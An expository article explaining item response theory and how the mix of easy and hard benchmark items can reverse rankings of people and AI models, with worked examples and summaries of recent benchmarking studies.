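# How the difficulty of benchmark items can reverse rankings of humans and AI models

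## Background: benchmark scores, item difficulty and item response theory

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to AI models to measure a skill such as mathematics or programming. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) splits the scoring of a model into three choices: which items to give it, how to mark each answer, and how to combine the marks. Ordinary accuracy uses the simplest option for each choice. The model gets all the items, each answer earns one point or none, and the benchmark score is the mean.

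Researchers often compare a model with people by giving both the same benchmark items. Two benchmarks of the same skill can rank them in opposite orders. Suppose a model scores 70% on one set of mathematics problems and people average 80%, while on a second set the same model scores 45% and the same people average 35%. The sets differ in how many easy and hard items they contain and in who finds those items hard, and a single percentage does not show either difference.

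A human baseline is the score that stands for people, together with the rules for whom researchers test, under what conditions, and how they combine the results. These rules vary a great deal. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, scores models on how many actions they take rather than on their share of right answers. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the metric, which compares a model's actions on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. A model scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the baseline, so the human score is 100% by construction. Verified scores of leading models rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*,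 and in December Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, though only with a special test setup.

### The Rasch model and its extensions

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for analyzing test scores. Psychometricians, who study mental testing, developed it for school and aptitude tests. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, trace its foundations to work by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch in 1960 and by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick in 1968. Its main advantage over the older practice of comparing total scores is that it can place people who took different items on the same scale. Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, notes that many large testing programs, including the international school comparisons PISA and TIMSS, now use it to construct and score their tests.

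IRT starts from the single answer and not from the total. Each test taker, whether a person or an AI model, has a number for ability, written θ (theta). Each item has a number for difficulty, written b. Both numbers are positions on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance P of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

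The logistic function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the gap is zero and the chance of a correct answer is one half. An item of difficulty 2 is therefore one that a test taker of ability 2 gets right half the time.

| Gap θ − b | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success P | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

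Each increase of one in the top row multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. Going from a gap of 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the probability of success, while going from 2 to 3 adds only 7, because little room remains below 100%.

The formula assumes that one number per test taker is enough to describe what the test measures, and that once this number is known, success on one item gives no further information about success on another. The word "ability" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) limits it to performance within a given benchmark domain and testing procedure, and cautions against reading it as general intelligence.

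Real items differ in more than difficulty. Some separate strong test takers from weak ones sharply, and others barely do. The two-parameter model therefore gives each item a discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

A test taker one unit above the item's difficulty has a 0.88 chance of success if the discrimination, a, is 2, a 0.73 chance if a is 1, and a 0.62 chance if a is 0.5. For a test taker one unit below, the chances are 0.12, 0.27 and 0.38. The gap between these two test takers is therefore 76 percentage points when a is 2 but only 24 when a is 0.5. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) describes difficulty as the item's location on the scale and discrimination as the steepness of its curve, and adds that neither shows whether the item measures the intended ability. Low discrimination can be a warning sign, though. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the low-discrimination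 items in their benchmarks had wrong labels.

Multiple-choice items need one more number, since a test taker who knows nothing will still be right now and then. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

With four answer options, c is about 0.25. If a is 1, a test taker whose ability is three units below the item's difficulty then succeeds 29% of the time instead of 5%. One whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 50%.

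Psychometricians disagree about whether more parameters are better. Advocates of the Rasch model believe sound measurement requires all items to discriminate equally, so they would rather drop an item that violates this requirement than change the formula. Others add parameters until the formula fits the data.

### Estimating ability and difficulty

Researchers can't observe θ or b directly, so they estimate them from a table with a row for each test taker, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in every cell. They look for the abilities and difficulties that make this table most probable. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) describe a classic method in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*. It starts with rough abilities, such as each test taker's number of right answers, and holds them fixed to find the item parameters that fit best. It then holds the item parameters fixed, re-estimates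 the abilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Half of that loop is easy to work through by hand. Suppose three items have known difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a test taker gets two of them right. Under the Rasch model, the best estimate of θ is the value at which the expected number of right answers is also two. That value is about 0.8, where the chances of getting the three items right are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45.

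A test taker who gets everything right has no finite ability estimate, because a higher θ always fits a little better. An item that nobody solves has no finite difficulty estimate, for the same reason. Analysts usually assume beforehand that extreme values are unlikely, which keeps the estimates finite, but they still can't tell how hard the unsolved item is. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) makes this a central objection to measuring an item's difficulty by who fails it.

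The ability scale is partly a convention. Ability and difficulty enter the formula only through the gap θ − b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and the analyst can put zero anywhere. When discrimination can vary, the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the discriminations leaves every chance of success the same. According to Chen and colleagues, analysts usually fix the scale by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the Rasch model, setting a to 1 fixes the unit. An ability of 1.5 therefore has meaning only relative to the chosen scale, and it is meaningless to call one test-taker "twice as able" as another.

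IRT reached AI evaluation in the 2010s. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo fitted it to game-playing programs, with each video game as an item. Later studies of language models had much larger tables of results. Hofmann and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, and could then estimate a new model's ability without refitting the item parameters. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks.

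One number per model works tolerably well within a single benchmark, but it fails across benchmarks that reward different behaviour. Hofmann and colleagues got better results from a separate scale for each of their six benchmarks than from one scale for all six or a version with several abilities per model. Rivera and colleagues needed three abilities to account for 77% of the variation between models. Some of their benchmarks ranked models in nearly opposite orders, since one kind rewards refusing harmful requests and another rewards not refusing harmless ones.

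A school test may have many thousands of takers, whereas an AI benchmark has tens or hundreds of distinct models, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* points out that item estimates can be much less precise as a result. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used only 12 models on most of their benchmarks, but let each model try every item up to 32 times. They concluded from a leave-one-out check that 12 models were enough for stable difficulty estimates. The check is good evidence that the estimates do not depend on one unusual model, but not that they would hold for a different population of test takers, and people may well find different items hard.

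### Two curves from one formula

The Rasch formula can be plotted as two kinds of curve. An item's curve, or item characteristic curve, shows how the chance of success on that item rises with ability, in an S-shape from near 0 to near 1. A test taker's success curve shows how that test taker's chance of success falls as items get harder. Psychometricians call the success curve the person response function, and Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo call it the agent characteristic curve when the test taker is an AI system. It is the more useful curve for comparing a model with people because it describes one test taker across a whole benchmark.

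A success curve can be measured with simple statistics. Trabin and Weiss (1979), in *The Person Response Curve*, gave 151 college students a vocabulary test of 216 items, sorted the items into bands of difficulty, and plotted each student's share of right answers in each band. They then compared the result with the curve that the three-parameter model predicted from the student's estimated ability. The prediction was good for more than 90% of the students, so for most of them a single number summarised the whole curve. Trabin and Weiss suggest that something besides ability affected the answers of the few students who deviated significantly, and the possible causes that interested them included guessing and carelessness. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applies the same method to AI, fitting a logistic curve to a model's share of successes at each difficulty.

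Under the Rasch model, a test taker's success curve always falls as item difficulty rises. *The person response function as a tool in person-fit research* (Sijtsma and Meijer, 2001) shows that the curve can rise in places if items differ in discrimination. For example, a test taker of ability 2 gets an item with difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 0.5 right 73% of the time, but gets a nominally harder item with b = 0.5 and a = 2 right 95% of the time.

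A curve showing that performance falls with difficulty is also somewhat circular if difficulty is defined by failures. Hernández-Orallo avoids this by deriving difficulty from the item itself. His items are sequences to continue, and their difficulty, in bits, combines the length of the shortest known description of the pattern with the amount of computing needed to carry it out. Twelve language models still did worse as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and performance. At least for this kind of puzzle, then, the decline is not just an artefact of how difficulty is defined.

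### The score as a weighted average

A benchmark score is the average height of the success curve, taken over the items that the benchmark happens to contain. Sun and colleagues write it this way: if s(z) is a test taker's chance of success at difficulty z, and the n items have difficulties z₁ to zₙ, the expected score is

S = (1/n) × [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)]

Every item has the same weight, so a difficulty band counts toward the score in proportion to the number of items in it. Whoever chose the items therefore also set the weight of each band, knowingly or not, through the difficulty distribution (the spread of items from easy to hard).

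Take a test taker of ability 1 and a benchmark of 100 items in three bands, under the Rasch model.

| Band | Difficulty b | Share of items | Chance of success | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 50% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Middle | 1 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Hard | 3 | 20% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmark | | 100% | | 0.61 |

The score is 61%. If we swap the shares of the easy and hard bands, so that half the items are hard and a fifth are easy, the same test taker, with the same ability and success curve, scores 39%. A test taker would need an ability of about 2.4 to score 61% on this second benchmark.

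Existing benchmarks differ in these weights. Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks, rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1, and calculated how far the items would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread. The distance was at least 0.1 for 10 of the 25. Among mathematics benchmarks, it was 0.164 for MATH-500 and 0.064 for OlympiadBench. Because of the rescaling, these figures describe the spread within each benchmark, not which of the two is harder. They use an even spread as a neutral default when nobody knows which difficulties matter most, and do not count an uneven spread as a fault if it matches the purpose of the test. If nobody has stated a purpose, the weights depend on which items the writers happened to produce.

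## When a change of items can reverse a ranking

Changing the share of easy and hard items changes every test taker's score, but not always who scores higher. If one ability scale describes all the test takers, no choice of items can reverse the order of any two of them. A true ranking reversal is therefore a sign that no single scale describes them all.

### Why a single scale rules out reversals

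Take two test takers, A and B, and let A be the abler, so that θ_A > θ_B. Suppose that the chance of success on item i depends only on ability, through a curve P_i, and that every item's curve rises with ability. Then P_i(θ_A) is greater than P_i(θ_B) on each item. A benchmark score is an average of these chances with weights w_i that are never negative and add up to 1, so A's expected lead is

S_A − S_B = Σ w_i × [P_i(θ_A) − P_i(θ_B)]

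Every bracket is positive, so the sum is positive whatever the weights. A has the better expected score on every item mix.

The proof assumes only that each item's curve rises with ability. It therefore covers the Rasch model, as well as the two- and three-parameter models if discriminations are positive, because an item's discrimination and guessing floor are the same for A and B. It also holds for items with unusually shaped curves. *Child development with the D-score*, a guide to measuring development from milestones, gives an example with a small set of items, one of which has a step-like curve. A child of ability −2 passes an item of difficulty −3 about 60% of the time and one of difficulty −1 about 10% of the time. A child of ability 2 passes them 97% and 90% of the time. The step-like item causes a sharp drop in the middle of the success curves, but the abler child still has the higher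 chance of passing.

The item mix can still change the size of the lead. Because the Rasch curve flattens near 100%, test takers of ability 1 and 0 have expected scores 23 percentage points apart on items of difficulty 0 but only 3 points apart on items of difficulty −3. A benchmark full of easy items can make a large difference in ability look like a near tie. The ratio of the two test takers' odds of success, however, is the same on both kinds of item.

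Georg Rasch wanted comparisons between people to have this stronger property, in which even the size of the difference does not depend on the items. *On Specific Objectivity* (Rasch, 1977) traces this aim to a 1951 commission from the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs, which wanted to know how reading had developed in 125 former pupils with serious reading difficulties. Their teachers had given them harder texts as they improved, so nobody could compare the raw error counts. Rasch warned that without this property, conclusions about people would depend on which items the tester happened to choose.

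*Invariance of Comparisons* (Tutz, 2023) shows that any model of the form P = F(θ − b), with F strictly increasing, shares this property with Rasch's formula. Applying F⁻¹ to both chances of success and subtracting gives F⁻¹(P_A) − F⁻¹(P_B) = θ_A − θ_B, which does not depend on the item's difficulty b. For A and B to keep the same order on every item, it is enough that the chance of success on each item rises with ability.

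Some items have a falling curve, though. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo found 4 Atari games out of 41, and 6 out of 154 games from a second collection, on which abler programs tended to do worse. One was *Tennis*, where scoring points takes fairly elaborate play, but a simple program can avoid heavy losses by never serving. A benchmark made up of such games would rank the weaker programs highest. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo treat these items as anomalies that evaluators should handle with extreme care.

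Changing the mix of items can reverse the ranking of two test takers if, and only if, each is more likely than the other to succeed on at least one item. If each is, an evaluator can put all the weight on the items that favour one, then move it to the items that favour the other. If one test taker is ahead on every item, no weighting can put the other ahead. Finding the same order on two benchmarks is weaker evidence that two test takers share a scale, since those who do not may still keep their order on the mixes that somebody happened to try.

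### Two success curves that cross

The smallest change to the Rasch model that allows a reversal is to give each test taker a slope:

P = σ(α(θ − b))

Here α (alpha) is the steepness of one test taker's success curve, whereas the discrimination a belongs to an item and is the same for every test taker. θ is still the difficulty at which the test taker succeeds half the time. Suppose a human has α = 0.5 and θ = 1, and a model has α = 2 and θ = 0.5.

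| Item difficulty b | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Model | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The human misses some easy items and solves a fair number of hard ones. The model is almost perfect up to a point and then collapses. Their curves cross where α_H(θ_H − b) equals α_M(θ_M − b), which gives

b* = (α_M θ_M − α_H θ_H) / (α_M − α_H) = (1 − 0.5) / (2 − 0.5) = 1/3

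If the two slopes are equal, the denominator is zero and there is no crossing point, which is the Rasch case again.

Now build benchmarks out of just two kinds of item, easy ones at b = −2 and hard ones at b = 2.

| Share of easy items | Human score | Model score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 80% | Model, by 7 points |
| 65% | 66% | 66% | Tie |
| 50% | 60% | 52% | Human, by 8 points |

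The human's and the model's abilities and slopes are the same in every row. The share of easy items at which they tie depends on the size of each side's lead. The human leads by 33 points on the hard items and the model leads by 17.6 points on the easy ones, so they tie at 33 / (33 + 17.6), or about 65% easy items. If all the items in a benchmark were easier than b = 1/3, the model would lead on every mix of them.

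Psychometricians have long known about such curves but have paid them less attention than crossing item curves. Perkins and Engelhard (2009), in *Crossing Person Response Functions*, drew success curves for three imaginary people, A, B and C. With Rasch curves, the three kept the same order on every set of items. When each person's curve had its own slope and guessing floor, the order from worst to best was A, B, C on easy items and B, C, A on hard ones, so A moved from last to first while B and C never swapped. These curves are constructed and show only that such a reversal is possible. Perkins and Engelhard still conclude that analysts who routinely check whether items behave differently for different groups should also check whether individual people behave differently across subsets of items.

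In AI evaluation, the same point goes back at least to Hernández-Orallo's *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014). He notes that one agent may do worse than another at difficulty 3 and better at difficulty 7. He draws two success curves with the same area under them, one better on easy tasks and the other on hard tasks, and says that choosing between them depends on what the evaluator cares about. His score for the C-test, a test made of letter sequences to continue, makes that choice explicit. It multiplies the success rate at each difficulty h by h^e and adds up the results, so a larger e gives more weight to hard items. Suppose one agent solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing from 6 to 10, while another solves half the items at every difficulty from 1 to 10. They tie at 5 points each when e = 0, but the second agent wins by 27.5 to 15 when e = 1.

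One test taker's curve can be flatter than another's because its skills are patchy. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo define an agent's generality by how little its results vary among problems of the same difficulty. An agent with maximal generality solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. A change of items can't reverse the ranking of two such agents. If one solves everything up to difficulty 5 and the other up to difficulty 2, the first solves everything the second does. They add that a single right-or-wrong answer per item isn't enough to estimate an agent's slope separately, which requires graded scores or success probabilities. Repeated attempts can supply these.

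Another possible answer is that the difficulty scale is wrong for that test taker. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) fits each AI system a curve with a slope and a position, and treats the slope as a measure of how well the chosen kind of difficulty predicts success. Some of the fitted curves are fairly flat. A flat human curve may likewise mean only that the analyst sorted the items by the wrong kind of difficulty. If models and people find different items hard, many items that models usually fail will be easy for people, and people will look inconsistent on a scale built from models' answers. Averaging over many people can also produce a flatter curve than any single person's, so a flat human baseline may partly reflect how researchers computed it.

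### Several abilities, uneven items, guesses and slips

Crossing slopes need a change in difficulty to reverse a ranking, but when a benchmark tests several abilities, a change of content is enough. Suppose half the items test recall and half test spatial reasoning, all at difficulty 1. A model has an ability of 2 in recall and 0 in spatial reasoning, and a person has 1 in both. The model answers 73% of the recall items and 27% of the spatial ones correctly, and the person answers 50% of each, so they tie. If the share of recall items rises to 60%, with every item still at difficulty 1, the model leads by 55% to 50%. If it falls to 40%, the person leads by 50% to 45%.

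*ReLE* (2026) ranked 304 Chinese language models under different weightings of capabilities, such as one that favours reasoning and one that favours professional knowledge. Between their most and least favourable weightings, 65% of the models moved by 10 places or more, and 23% by 20 or more. Ten places is only about 3% of the list, and when models have close scores, a small difference can move them many places. The figures are good evidence that an overall rank depends on how capabilities are weighted, but they do not show that a model at the bottom could reach the top.

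Differential item functioning is a narrower failure, in which an item is easier for one group than for another even though their members have the same overall ability. Suppose A has ability 0.5 and B has ability 0. On ordinary items of difficulty 0, A scores 62% and B scores 50%. Some other items, perhaps because of their wording or format, are one unit harder for A than for B, so A scores 38% on them and B still scores 50%. If more than half the items are of this kind, B ranks first. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looks for such items between families of language models, then ranks the models again on items that favour no family, keeping the same balance of subjects and of easy and hard items. Models that were nearly tied can then swap places. Since leaderboards often separate models by less than one percentage point, a small bias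 in a few items is enough to change their order.

The last two causes are guesses and slips, when their rates depend on the test taker. Guessing sets a floor of 25% on a four-option question, which leaves the ranking unchanged if everyone guesses but can reverse it if only some do. Suppose a person of ability 1 leaves unknown answers blank, while a model of ability 0 always guesses. At difficulty 0, the person leads by 73% to 63%. At difficulty 4, the model leads by 26% to 5%, and nearly all of its score comes from guessing.

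Careless slips can reverse a ranking at the easy end of the scale. Suppose the same person answers every item but loses one right answer in ten to carelessness, while the model never slips and guessing is useless. The person leads by 45% to 27% at difficulty 1. At difficulty −3 the model leads by 95% to 88%, because the items are so easy that carelessness lowers the person's score more than lower ability lowers the model's.

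| Cause | Change of items that can reverse the order |
|---|---|
| Slopes that differ by test taker | More easy or more hard items |
| Several abilities | Different content, even at the same difficulty |
| Differential item functioning | More items that suit one group |
| Guessing by some test takers only | More hard items with answer options |
| Slips by some test takers only | More very easy items |

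When people overtake a model on a harder benchmark, the reversal could be due to difficulty, content or format, because harder benchmarks tend to differ from easier ones in all three. Evaluators can narrow down the explanations by changing one feature at a time. For example, if the ranking reverses between easy and hard items with the same content and format, slopes, guesses and slips are more likely explanations than a second ability.

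### Telling reversals from noise

The proof above is about expected scores, but observed scores also depend on luck. If two test takers with abilities of 0.2 and 0 on the Rasch scale each answer 30 items of difficulty 0, their expected scores are 55% and 50%, yet the weaker one will score higher about 30% of the time. With 1,000 items, this drops to about 1%. Two short benchmarks can therefore easily rank such a pair differently even when the common scale holds perfectly.

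Two benchmarks show a reversal only if each test taker leads on one of them by more than chance would explain. In the worked example with crossing slopes, the leads are 7 and 8 points. If each benchmark has 100 items and each test taker answers every item once, the standard error of each lead is 4 to 5 points, so neither lead is convincing. With 500 items per benchmark, the standard error is about 2 points, and both leads are convincing.

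A lead can also depend on how a test is run. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) compared 12 language models on multiple-choice items under many configurations of the harness, the software that gives a model the questions and reads its answers. Neighbouring models in the ranking tied on every item that they answered stably, and nearly all of the gaps between them came from the items on which they were least confident. An evaluator could put any of four models first by choosing among configurations that any evaluator would defend. In one case, replacing the letters of the answer options with digits swapped the top two models. The items stayed the same, so these changes of order don't count as ranking reversals in the sense used here. But someone comparing two benchmarks that use different harnesses can't tell such changes from real reversals.

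The same doubt applies to some studies that reweight existing results. *RankLLM* (2026) gives more credit for harder questions and compares the resulting ranks with those from plain accuracy. Models ranked 21st to 30th by accuracy moved by 2.4 places on average and by 4 at most, more than those ranked higher. The paper suggests that weaker models differ more in whether their points come from easy or hard questions. That would be a difference in slopes, and it is plausible. But weak models get few hard questions right, and giving those few answers more weight makes the scores noisier, which could also explain the larger moves. A second set of questions at the same difficulties would help to settle this, because real differences in slope should reappear.

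### How far the item mix can move before the order changes

Suppose that an evaluator knows which difficulty distribution matters, perhaps from the tasks that users bring, but has a benchmark with a different one. Sun and colleagues prove a bound on how misleading the benchmark can be. Let D_target be one test taker's lead over another under the distribution that matters, and D_B the lead on the benchmark. Let W be the average distance that the benchmark's items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target. This is the Wasserstein distance, the same measure that they used to see how far 25 benchmarks are from an even spread. Finally, let L be the greatest steepness of the gap function, which is the lead plotted against difficulty. Then

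|D_B − D_target| ≤ L × W

If the lead under the target is larger than L × W, the benchmark must put the two in the same order.

We can prove this by moving the items one at a time. Moving an item by a distance d changes the lead on that item by at most L × d. The average lead therefore changes by at most L times the average distance, so a lead larger than that can't shrink to zero.

In the worked example, the target benchmark has 50% easy items, and the human leads on it by 7.7 points. The gap function is steepest near b = 0.5, where the lead changes by about 38 points per unit of difficulty, so L is 38. Raising the share of easy items to 80% moves 30% of the items by four units, so W is 1.2 and L × W is about 45 points. This is more than the human's lead, so the bound does not rule out a reversal, and one does occur. The bound guarantees the human's lead only if no more than about 5% of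 the items move from one band to the other, but the human actually stays ahead until 15% have moved. The guaranteed range is smaller because the bound applies the steepest slope of the gap function at every difficulty.

The bound gives a rough estimate of how large a lead must be to rule out a reversal. The most even of the 25 benchmarks was CORE-Bench Hard, which asks AI agents to reproduce the results of published research. Its distance from an even spread was 0.036, compared with 0.164 for MATH-500. If L is 0.5, the lead changes at a rate of at most 50 points over the full range. A test taker who leads by more than 8.2 points under an even spread is then certain to lead on MATH-500 too, while on CORE-Bench Hard a lead of more than 1.8 points is enough. L depends on the two test takers, so a benchmark's distance alone isn't enough to determine the risk of a reversal.

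Sun and colleagues widen the margin by √(2 ln(2/δ) / (nk)) to allow for sampling error, where n is the number of items, k is the number of attempts at each, and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. At a risk of 5%, this adds 4.3 points for 500 items with 8 attempts each, which is how they ran MATH-500, and 8.8 points for a 30-problem mathematics contest with 32 attempts at each problem. It adds 12 points if each test taker has one attempt at each of 500 items, as people usually do. These are worst-case figures, and an ordinary standard error would be smaller.

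Sun and colleagues also argue for their default target, the even spread. Suppose that one model leads another by 10 points on average over the whole difficulty range, but nobody knows where on the range the lead lies. If a target puts 80% of its weight on the easier half, the leader could end up 44 points behind in the worst case, where all its losses fall among the easy items. Sun and colleagues prove that an even spread is the only target that keeps the full 10-point lead in every case.

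The argument's worst case is a test taker who wins every item in one region and loses every item in another, but real success curves are much smoother than that. A more serious problem is that what counts as "even" depends on where the scale begins and ends. If the human and the model from the worked example get items spread evenly from b = −2 to b = 2, the model leads by 62.0% to 61.4%. If the items are spread evenly from −3 to 3, the human leads by 60.5% to 58.3%. Hernández-Orallo similarly noted in 2014 that one agent may do better when all difficulties from 1 to 10 count equally, and another when the range goes up to 20. Sun and colleagues set the ends of each scale at the benchmark's easiest and hardest items, so a single very hard item can stretch the scale and change what counts as even. Their target is a reasonable convention for comparing benchmarks, but it does not settle which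 of two test takers with crossing curves is better.

### Gaps and ceilings

A benchmark can also have no items in the region where a ranking changes. Sun and colleagues measured the widest gap between items on each benchmark's difficulty scale, and on 8 of the 25 benchmarks it covered at least a tenth of the range. The largest gap, 0.217 of the range, was on AMC23, a set of 40 problems from a school mathematics competition. Small benchmarks are bound to have gaps, but HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, also had one of 0.165. CORE-Bench Hard had one of 0.113, although its items were evenly spread overall.

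Their theorem about gaps concerns progress during training. If a model improves only within a stretch of difficulty that fits inside the widest gap, no statistical test on the benchmark can reliably detect the improvement, however often the evaluator repeats the run. If the stretch is wider than that gap, at least one item must fall within the stretch, and enough repetitions will reveal the change. Likewise, if one test taker leads a second only inside a gap, the benchmark will show the second ahead or level on every item.

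Sun and colleagues propose filling gaps in difficulty by having a language model rewrite existing items until they reach the missing difficulty. Twelve other models attempt each new item to determine its difficulty, and human experts check the final items. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The method helps with gaps between existing items, but it can do less for a benchmark whose hardest items are too easy, since the range ends at the hardest item.

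Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined that problem in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. They fitted a four-parameter model to the answers of 12 language models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, using neural networks to estimate the parameters. The fourth parameter is a ceiling, the highest chance of success that even a very able language model has on an item. It can fall below 100% if the question is vague or flawed. Because an item's ceiling is the same for every language model, the four-parameter model also rules out reversals.

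Even the harder benchmarks in Zhou and colleagues' sample had mostly moderate items for the best models. Some models had abilities above 3 on a scale where item difficulties could be as low as 1. They also calculated how steeply each item's curve rises at the best model's ability, which shows how much room a better model has to stand out. The values were low on most benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the most room, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had the least. The sample included Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and later models are stronger, so these items must separate the best models even less well today.

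Saturation of this kind shrinks leads until something else decides the order, but it does not reverse a ranking by itself. Under the Rasch model, test takers of ability 3 and 4 are 24 percentage points apart on items of difficulty 3.5, but only about 1 point apart on items of difficulty −1. A slip rate of 2%, or a handful of wrong answer keys that favour the weaker test taker, would erase that 1-point lead.

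Zhou and colleagues also tried to get a clearer ranking by selecting items. They compared their rankings with one from two public sites where people vote on models' answers, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For the strong models, the ranking from all items agreed poorly with the votes, with a τ of 0.24. Using a thousand items chosen to be most informative about the models' abilities raised τ to 0.90. With the weaker models included, τ rose only from 0.64 to 0.69.

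The jump among strong models is large, but it involved at most eight models, so a few swapped pairs can change the figure a lot. Zhou and colleagues also chose the items using parameters estimated from the same models' answers, and voters may reward qualities that the benchmarks do not test. The result does show that the order among strong models was very sensitive to the choice of items, far more so than the order of strong models relative to weak ones.

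### What difficulty estimates from models leave open

Using Sun and colleagues' figures to study reversals creates a tension, because they estimated item difficulties with the Rasch model. If that model were exactly right, no change of items could reverse a ranking. The theorem does not assume the Rasch model. It takes the difficulties as given and allows success curves of any shape, including ones that cross. But crossing curves contradict the model used to estimate the difficulties, so those estimates are at best an approximate way to sort the items.

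Sun and colleagues compared the Rasch model with more complex ones. It scored better than the two-parameter model on 21 of the 25 benchmarks, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters, and on the other four the two-parameter estimates were unreliable. This supports their difficulty estimates but provides little evidence about reversals, which the two-parameter model also rules out because it gives slopes to items and not to test takers. Models with two or three abilities would allow reversals, but most of those fits failed to converge, so the question remains open.

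Adding item slopes can also make difficulty estimates unstable. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* shows that this happens when an item barely separates strong from weak models, because the calculation divides by a number close to zero. In MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of school and university subjects, mean discrimination, or slope, was lowest in college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics. An analyst who sorts such items into difficulty bands may put many of them in the wrong band.

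The raw results give some evidence against a single scale. For each item, Sun and colleagues counted how often a model with a higher overall score did worse than one with a lower score. This happened in 4% of comparisons on AIME24, a 30-problem mathematics contest, and in 26% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. If a single scale were correct, all of these reversals would be due to chance. Chance must explain much of the difference between the two benchmarks, since each model had 32 attempts at every AIME24 problem and only 4 at every MedQA question, but it is unclear whether chance explains all of it.

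Their pruning experiment is a more direct test. They removed items from the crowded parts of the difficulty range in each of eight mathematics benchmarks, then compared each benchmark's ranking of models with the ranking from the other seven. On average, the rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930. Removing the same number of items at random left it almost unchanged, at 0.895. The correlation rose most for Minerva-Math, from 0.601 to 0.790, and did not improve for AIME24, AMC23 or OlympiadBench. Under a single scale, choosing items by difficulty should not change the expected order of the models, so the improvement counts against the Rasch model. This evidence is modest, though, because it rests on 12 models, and items of similar difficulty may have shared other features that the pruning also removed.

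No people took part, so MATH-500's distance from an even spread of difficulty applies only to models. The same 500 problems could have a different spread of difficulty for people, and even a different order from easiest to hardest.

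## Items that are hard for people and items that are hard for models

People and models can share a difficulty scale only if they find roughly the same items hard. Researchers check this by measuring each item's difficulty separately for people and for models, then correlating the results. A rank correlation, such as Kendall's τ, is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Published figures range from about −0.5 to 0.7, partly because researchers define difficulty differently. Some use people's answers, while others use ratings, school grades or the time people took.

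### Difficulty measured from people's answers

Exams offer large samples of human answers. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used four: the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. They based human difficulty on the results of real test takers, including more than 300 medical students for each of the 667 medical questions. To estimate model difficulty, they gave the tests to 21 language models and fitted the Rasch model to the answers.

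| Test | Rank correlation of human and model difficulty | Items that over 90% of models solved | Same, among the hardest third for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

Of the medical questions that people found hardest, 70.4% were each solved by over 90% of the models. Much of this apparent disagreement about what is hard is a ceiling effect, since that share was 75.6% for the medical questions overall. On the other three tests, the share for people's hardest items was only 22% to 32%. On all four tests, it was lower than the share for the whole test, so models also tend to struggle more with the items that people find hardest. On the Cambridge test, for example, it was 22% for the third of items that people found hardest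 and about 42% for the rest.

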